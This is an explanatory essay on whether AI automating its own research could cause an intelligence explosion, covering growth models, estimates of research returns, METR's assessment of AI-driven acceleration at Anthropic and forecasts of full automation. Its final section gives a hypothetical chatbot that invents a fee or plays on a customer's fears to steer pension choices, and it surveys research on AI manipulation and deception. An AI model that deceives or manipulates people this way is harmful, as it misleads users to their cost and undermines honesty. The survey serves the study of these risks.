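The number of AI systems doing research could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write). Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI doesn't have this workforce today, because the estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as expert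 researchers and cost no more to run than current ones.

Counting researchers in this way has the odd implication, as Tadepalli notes, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord raises the related concern that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and the systems might be no more intelligent at the end than at the beginning. He adds that real systems could also work on raising their intelligence, so they might progress faster than in the model.

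### How long each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, like water filling a bath. In reality a company designs a system, trains it, tests it and only then uses it to help with the next one. The time one trip round this loop takes is the generation time. Ord rebuilt the model so that it tracks both the capability reached after each round and the time the round took. He proved that capability reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold:

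1. The generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, even over infinitely many rounds.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

The first condition is necessary because each round brings a finite gain. If every round takes at least a week, there are at most 52 rounds in a year, and 52 finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large they are. The rounds must also shrink fast enough that their total time is finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take two years in total, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on take an unlimited time.

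The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding 1 to capability in every round is enough, and so are gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A system with shrinking gains like these could therefore reach infinity if its rounds shortened quickly enough, but if they didn't, even huge gains in every round wouldn't be enough.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

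Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

| Year | Speed if doublings always take two years | Speed in Solomonoff's example | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
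| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

The floor makes no difference until year 3.75. From then on, computers double in speed every three months. This growth is only exponential, although it multiplies their speed by 16 each year.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself within seconds, but a system that improves only its tools would probably run out of useful changes soon, and improving the model itself currently takes months. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortened generation times, settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and then level off at some physical or practical limit.

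Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity. If monthly growth were 10 per cent, then 20 per cent, then 30 per cent and so on, doubling times would keep shrinking, but capability would be finite on every date. Kurzweil preferred this kind of model because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of acceleration, but they don't show that a mathematical singularity is coming.

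Some measures of AI could reach infinity without much happening. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like those in METR's test for as long as anyone liked without failing. Ord points out that such a model might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

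### Faster than institutions without reaching infinity

Whether growth becomes infinite matters mathematically, but a government would be in trouble long before that point. If a parliament takes two years to pass a law, computers in the example with a three-month floor become 256 times as fast in that time, and the law would have been written for machines that nobody used any more.

Society could struggle to keep up with faster progress even if the growth curve kept the same shape. Ord imagines AI making research ten times faster and changing nothing else. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, and a government elected for four years would face forty years' worth. Cunningham and colleagues expect regulators, courts, democratic procedures and infrastructure to lag behind. They also suggest that workers would find it harder to change occupations if the whole economy changed quickly.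 Some economists think American manufacturing workers had this difficulty when Chinese imports rose suddenly.

This worry depends on progress spreading beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could become dramatically better at making AI efficient, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while improving only gradually at running a hospital or settling a dispute. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. Institutions would then have more time to adapt, except where the narrow skills were themselves disruptive.

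### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether progress would accelerate depends on λ and β, and researchers usually combine them into the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ β

This ratio, r, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce improves efficiency more than enough to double the workforce again, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

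The exponent p is above 1 exactly when r is, but the two can differ in size. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, r is 2 and p is 1.4. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is still 2 but p is only 1.1. With k and A both starting at 1, A reaches infinity at time 2.5 in the first case and at time 10 in the second. So r is enough to tell whether progress would accelerate, but not how quickly.

Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate r in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so r and p are both about 1.39. They match only because β is close to 1.

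From these averages, Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI might progress after full automation. They start from an estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. In the model, each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Less than two months later, the calculated rate of progress becomes infinite. They think the model breaks down there, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can run only so fast.

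The model might break down much earlier. It assumes that r stays constant, though physical limits must eventually push it below 1. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than a doubling every few weeks. The estimates of r are also uncertain, as Tadepalli's comparison of published figures shows. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals for language models and the first computer vision estimate, and 95 per cent intervals for chess and inference.

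| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly inference efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the work of Erdil and colleagues and calls the evidence inconclusive, but recommends preparing in case returns are high enough.

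An average λ of 1.40 is also strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make the effect less than double. A likely explanation is that computing power, which grew rapidly in the same years, also sped up progress. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from larger computers. If so, r with a fixed stock of chips would be lower than the estimate from historical data.

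Other problems could make estimates of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill counted authors of published papers, which is an imperfect measure of how many people were working on a problem. Most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training, and including later improvements might raise r. They also measure how efficiently a developer can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the model runs (inference efficiency).

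For this reason, Tadepalli gives most weight to inference efficiency. He estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these logarithmic growth rates is 1.07, and slightly slower efficiency growth would have put it below 1.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Those estimates describe a world in which AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether present systems, which still work alongside people, are strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They define acceleration as self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time, a stricter meaning than usual.

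In their model, a gain in efficiency produces more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces further gains in efficiency. The strength of each link is the percentage change in the result for a 1 per cent change in the cause. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three strengths exceeds 1.

They set the strength of the link from research effort to efficiency at about 1, because both appear to have roughly tripled each year in the available data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this score, a strength of 6.5 in their units. The remaining link, from capability to research productivity, must therefore have a strength of at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more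 productive.

To see whether it does, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent, which would have made them more than nine times as productive.

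The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, it would be only about 4 per cent per point. The threshold is uncertain too. If the link from research effort to efficiency were as strong as the estimate of r for language models, 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, slightly less than the 9 per cent they calculated. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Ho and Whitfill counted people while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power as research effort. Still, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on rough numbers that could easily change.

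The 9 per cent figure could also become out of date, because it is an average over more than a year of models and the latest point may be worth more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result is therefore compatible with the calculation by Chan and colleagues. AI may help too little to sustain acceleration now, but enough once it can take over most of the work.

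Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder that research becomes. He calls the ratio a reproduction number, and improvements amplify themselves when it is above 1. Just above 1, this amplification is slow, so AI development could cross the threshold before anybody noticed an acceleration. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold if companies keep adding staff and chips. In his model, the industry as a whole can cross the threshold while every company on its own remains below it, because companies learn from each other's improvements.

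### Compute, data, time and stubborn tasks

Researchers test their ideas by training and running models, so a large AI research workforce would have to share the available chips. Such experiments are already the main use of research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 per cent to the final training of its models.

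If experiments have to grow as models do, Chan and colleagues report, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient software wouldn't solve the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full-size training runs in the same proportion. However, researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at such predictions, though nobody yet knows the limits of this approach.

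Chips may also be necessary to benefit from better algorithms. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising quality from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases.

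More capable AI could earn the money to buy more computing power, which would add an economic feedback loop to the technical one. But the economic loop is slower, since companies have to build factories, power supplies and data centres. It also needs public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers have partly got round this in mathematics and programming, where a model can try a problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research quite well, because an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. In biology, getting a result may require a slow and expensive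 experiment. A shortage of data might therefore limit an explosion to subjects where computers can check the results, rather than prevent it altogether.

That may be too optimistic about AI research itself. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Some of it, such as the gain from filtering out bad text, comes only once. Cunningham and colleagues think that companies could more easily keep expanding the data they use in later training, and that AI could help produce it.

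Training time limits growth even if chips and data are plentiful. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a three-month minimum is close to current practice. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, no matter how much research a company does in the meantime. Only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number would raise this limit.

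Companies can shorten the cycle by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. More efficient methods would also let a new model reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would help outsiders judge how fast an explosion could become.

The last obstacle is work that AI can't do. In Thorstad's example, speeding up nine-tenths of a process without limit makes the whole process at most ten times faster. This assumes that nothing can make up for the slow tenth. In Tadepalli's model, extra work on some tasks can partly compensate for too little work on others. Under his central assumption about how much it can compensate, if AI did nine-tenths of the tasks in unlimited amounts and people concentrated on the rest, they could produce about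 370 times as much research as before. With no compensation, the same formula gives Thorstad's factor of ten. The strength of this bottleneck therefore depends heavily on how much compensation is possible, which nobody has measured well.

Tadepalli also models a shrinking share of human-only work. He uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. If AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. People would always have some work, but their share could shrink fast enough for an explosion. This assumes that length is the only thing that makes a task hard, but AI might still be bad at some short tasks, such as choosing which idea to pursue, which may take a good researcher ten minutes.

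Automating more tasks isn't enough either, because a fixed stock of chips then has to cover more work. Efficiency must also improve quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven efficiency gains could produce only a growth spurt. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI improves only one of them, the total computing required can never fall by more than half.

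To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence. In 49 per cent of them, both automation and efficiency improved fast enough for an explosion. He cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and the model leaves out limits on computing for training and experiments. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

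## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Researchers outside the AI companies have to estimate the strength of the feedback loop from published papers and released models, but the companies use new systems in their own research before anyone else sees them. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to many of its internal records. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

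### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews. They also studied the test scores of unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, how much code people wrote and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team never tried the unreleased models itself and didn't ask to.

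Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a program or a language model can grade the result.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

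The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. An index also needs an assumption about how much harder the hard tests are than the easy ones, and changing that assumption can change whether the trend looks straight or curved. Brinsa reports that METR tried several such assumptions and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated.

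METR's estimate also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models, however, make a lasting speedup more likely, because their scores kept climbing quickly after the jump that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain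 the data from public models alone.

The tests also become less informative as models improve, because a test can't distinguish between two systems that both solve nearly all of it. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the skills that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

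### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Companies can also make faster progress by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because Anthropic had not been increasing its compute any faster than before. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, that means AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

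METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributed, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In the interviews, one researcher said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now try far more ideas. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant to human researchers, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had accused the company of overlooking this kind of acceleration. Anthropic had argued that its models were far from automating research completely, but AI can speed up research a good deal before it does all of it.

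Staff also estimated their own productivity in informal emoji polls on Slack. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In its May review, it had criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably.

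Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it wouldn't conflict with METR's figure of 2, because a person may finish their own part of a project in a twelfth of the time and then wait a week for a training run.

METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high if METR has underestimated causes other than AI, if the index gives too much weight to tasks that are easy to check, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, because Anthropic keeps automating more of its research, and because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

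Readers can't settle these questions for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to develop AI faster. The second reason is partly convincing, since a faster race would increase the danger that METR was investigating. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that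 month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and rapid progress is good news for investors.

METR had some protection against telling Anthropic what it wanted to hear, because it is funded by donations and had sole control over its conclusions. It also initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder and progress depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who studies the same question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The finding that Anthropic has accelerated is therefore fairly credible. The 80 per cent figure for AI's share is much weaker, because it is a guess based partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

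### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

In September, Cunningham and colleagues found that AI contributed too little to research for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's later assessment doesn't overturn that result, because it measured progress while Anthropic was still adding staff and computing power. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue after such inputs stopped growing, and no leading company has tried halting that growth.

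A rough calculation also suggests that the loop is still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the threshold at about a 15 per cent gain in AI research productivity for each extra point on the capability index. If AI has made research at Anthropic 1.8 times as productive, and the pace of progress rises in proportion, the whole gain would have to come from about four index points to meet that threshold. The two Claude models in their comparison are 16 points apart, so the gain is less than 4 per cent per point.

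However, an average can hide a steep recent rise. METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025, so the newest models may have contributed most of the gain. If the last four points brought nearly all of it, the loop would already be close to the threshold. The public evidence can't rule this out, because Anthropic has not published a reliable measure of how much each model helped.

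METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress in the next 12 months, including a lack of data, new algorithms, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no significant obstacle and sees a serious risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it isn't confident in this assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the assessment.

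### What the companies count

Most of the other figures that AI companies publish about AI's part in their research measure activity. The best known are about code. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, or added to its shared programs, in May. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount merged per engineer had been steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work for longer without help.

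Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. An AI system may write 500 lines where a good engineer would write 50.

Good code doesn't necessarily bring faster progress either. Suppose a research project takes ten days: three to write the code, five to run the experiment and two to interpret the result. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes about 7.4 days, so research speeds up by roughly a third. It may speed up more if researchers use the time they save to run experiments side by side, but that requires more chips, and the extra experiments may not produce any useful ideas.

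In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This index covers more of the research process than measures of code do, but it doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would become only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude is slow or leads mostly unimportant projects.

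Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites spending figures published by OpenAI as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. This shows that the company finds the agents worth running, but not how much they achieve, because more useful work, longer attempts or more failures could all have raised spending.

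Anthropic has also estimated the speed-up directly. In its public risk report in August, it described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks.

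The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. It matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at about the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Anthropic doesn't yet have a precise way to measure this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

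### Spending, catching up and messy work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that METR found an acceleration at Anthropic but gives two reasons to expect less from it. One is that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can copy methods others have shown to work, so its progress should slow once it reaches the front. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation.

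The other reason is money. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to companies putting in money and other resources at a faster rate, though they don't settle how large AI's own contribution was. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so this contradicts its finding less directly than it seems to. Companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. Some of the spending is on AI labour, such as a researcher's $7,000 worth of agents a day, so "more spending" and "more help from AI" can describe the same thing.

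Naam's main objection concerns the tasks that AI can do on its own. Forecasters often rely on METR's time horizon. At a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50, the horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Some forecasters have since estimated newer models' horizons from their scores on the capability index, using the rule that about five extra points double the horizon.

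Naam compares these estimates with data from inside two AI companies. OpenAI published success rates for real tasks that its researchers had given to AI, first in September and more fully in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The tasks on which AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time were only about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools that the AI used. Estimates from the capability index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

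Part of the gap comes from the way METR measures time. Its figures reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the difference between tests and real work. Testers choose tasks with a clear right answer so that they can grade them automatically. In real work, a researcher's instructions may be vague, and the researcher may only discover what they wanted after seeing the result.

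A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would close in less than two years if the horizon in real work doubled every 131 days, as the horizon METR measures has since 2023. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October. A few months of data can't establish a trend, and researchers may have given the newer models harder tasks of the same length. Still, these records of real AI research are better evidence about unsupervised work than an extrapolation from test scores.

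They are weaker evidence against METR's finding, because AI doesn't have to be reliable to save time. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a researcher eight hours, and checking its work takes an hour. The researcher spends one hour when the agent succeeds and nine when it fails, an average of five, so the work goes 1.6 times as fast even though the agent's success rate is well below 80 per cent. AI could therefore be roughly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic even if it still can't do most of that research alone.

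People still have to check each result under this arrangement, so the number of researchers limits how many agents a company can use well. To go much faster, the company would need agents it could trust without checking, or a practical automatic way to catch their mistakes. OpenAI's and Google's success rates suggest that neither company has such agents for long tasks yet.

Naam also calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the strongest evidence for such an important claim. Outsiders can use OpenAI's task data to argue about how to adjust a success rate, as Naam does, but they can't do the same with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried than Naam about an intelligence explosion, also wanted fewer redactions and suggested that the US Congress demand the full version.

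### When might AI take over AI research?

Most of the forecasts in the table are responses to METR's assessment or to the same period of progress, but OpenAI's target and Kurzweil's date for the singularity are older. The dates refer to different events, so the earliest and latest don't necessarily conflict.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
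| Benjamin Todd | Near-full automation of that research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Full recursive self-improvement, if current trends simply continue | Possibly before November 2027 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (a target) | March 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly within months |
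| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 |

"Full" recursive self-improvement usually means that AI designs and develops its successor without human help, which is stricter than the ordinary sense of the term. Mowshowitz calls his extrapolation naive and lists ways it could fail, such as an unexpected bottleneck or the companies deciding to stop.

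Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. Such data are hard to extrapolate because a share can't exceed 100 per cent and must level off at some point. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work grew by the same factor over the next six months as they did between February and August 2026, Claude would lead more than 90 per cent of the work by February 2027. Todd's forecast is more cautious. The remaining work may also be the hardest to hand over, in which case Claude's share would level off long before full automation.

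Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Within about three months he had changed his mind, and he now expects it by 2030, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition. In 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

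Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a new concept because it helps people understand the subject, while an AI company mostly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody understands why it works. A system that tries thousands of known ideas in new combinations could therefore be very valuable.

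Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Several had already seen that its main ingredient, attention, helped with long sequences and made training easier to split across chips. This suggests that useful combinations can go unnoticed and that a persistent search might find them. But the right ingredients are easier to pick out in hindsight. In 2015 the same search would also have turned up many combinations that looked just as promising but didn't work, and somebody would have had to pay to test them.

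Patel's argument therefore depends on how well AI can test ideas with small experiments, since an idea for a better model may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one. If AI gets better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, AI research will become more like mathematics and Patel's dates will look more reasonable. Otherwise, the number of ideas will grow faster than the capacity to test them.

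The same disagreement extends to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as a sign that reality is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the original version overstated the length of the tasks AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. They are measuring different things, since Mowshowitz compares the pace of research with AI's help and Naam compares what AI can do alone. The group has since revised its forecasts. In the original scenario, by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do tasks that take a person more than a year. That prediction can be tested directly with success rates like those from OpenAI and Google.

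## By what means could AI shape what people perceive and want?

Existing AI systems can already use words and images on a screen to change what someone believes or wants. They can do this through at least five mechanisms, which differ in how far they leave the person's own reasoning intact.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose a company's chatbot advises customers on pensions, and the company earns more when they choose pension A over pension B. The chatbot could compare the fees and recommend A because it is cheaper. It could invent a fee for B. Or, without saying anything false, it could keep reminding a nervous customer how many pensioners run out of money until the customer picks A to end the worry.

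*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which is open about its goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and autonomy. Deception is a form of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief.

Deception can work without bypassing the target's reasoning. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper about AI agents influencing each other, describes deception as changing the factual premises from which the target reasons. A customer who avoids pension B because of the invented fee is reasoning correctly from a false premise. The nervous customer has only true premises, but is acting on fear instead of comparing the two pensions.

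Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to linking manipulation so closely to secrecy, because guilt trips are manipulative too. A person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction between manipulation and legitimate influence contentious in practice.

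Researchers also disagree about the role of intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates four questions: whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether it acts covertly, and whether it does harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could infer intent from the designers' aims or from effects they should have foreseen. Intent matters a great deal for assigning blame, but an AI system could control what people perceive and want without intending to.

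### Argument in conversation

A chatbot can ask a person what they think and offer facts and arguments on that point, whereas a leaflet has to answer the average reader's objections. When the person replies, the chatbot can address their remaining doubts. If they change their mind, it is because the new position now seems better supported.

AI can change people's beliefs by reasoning with them, and this can make those beliefs more accurate. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites research in which long conversations with language models lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

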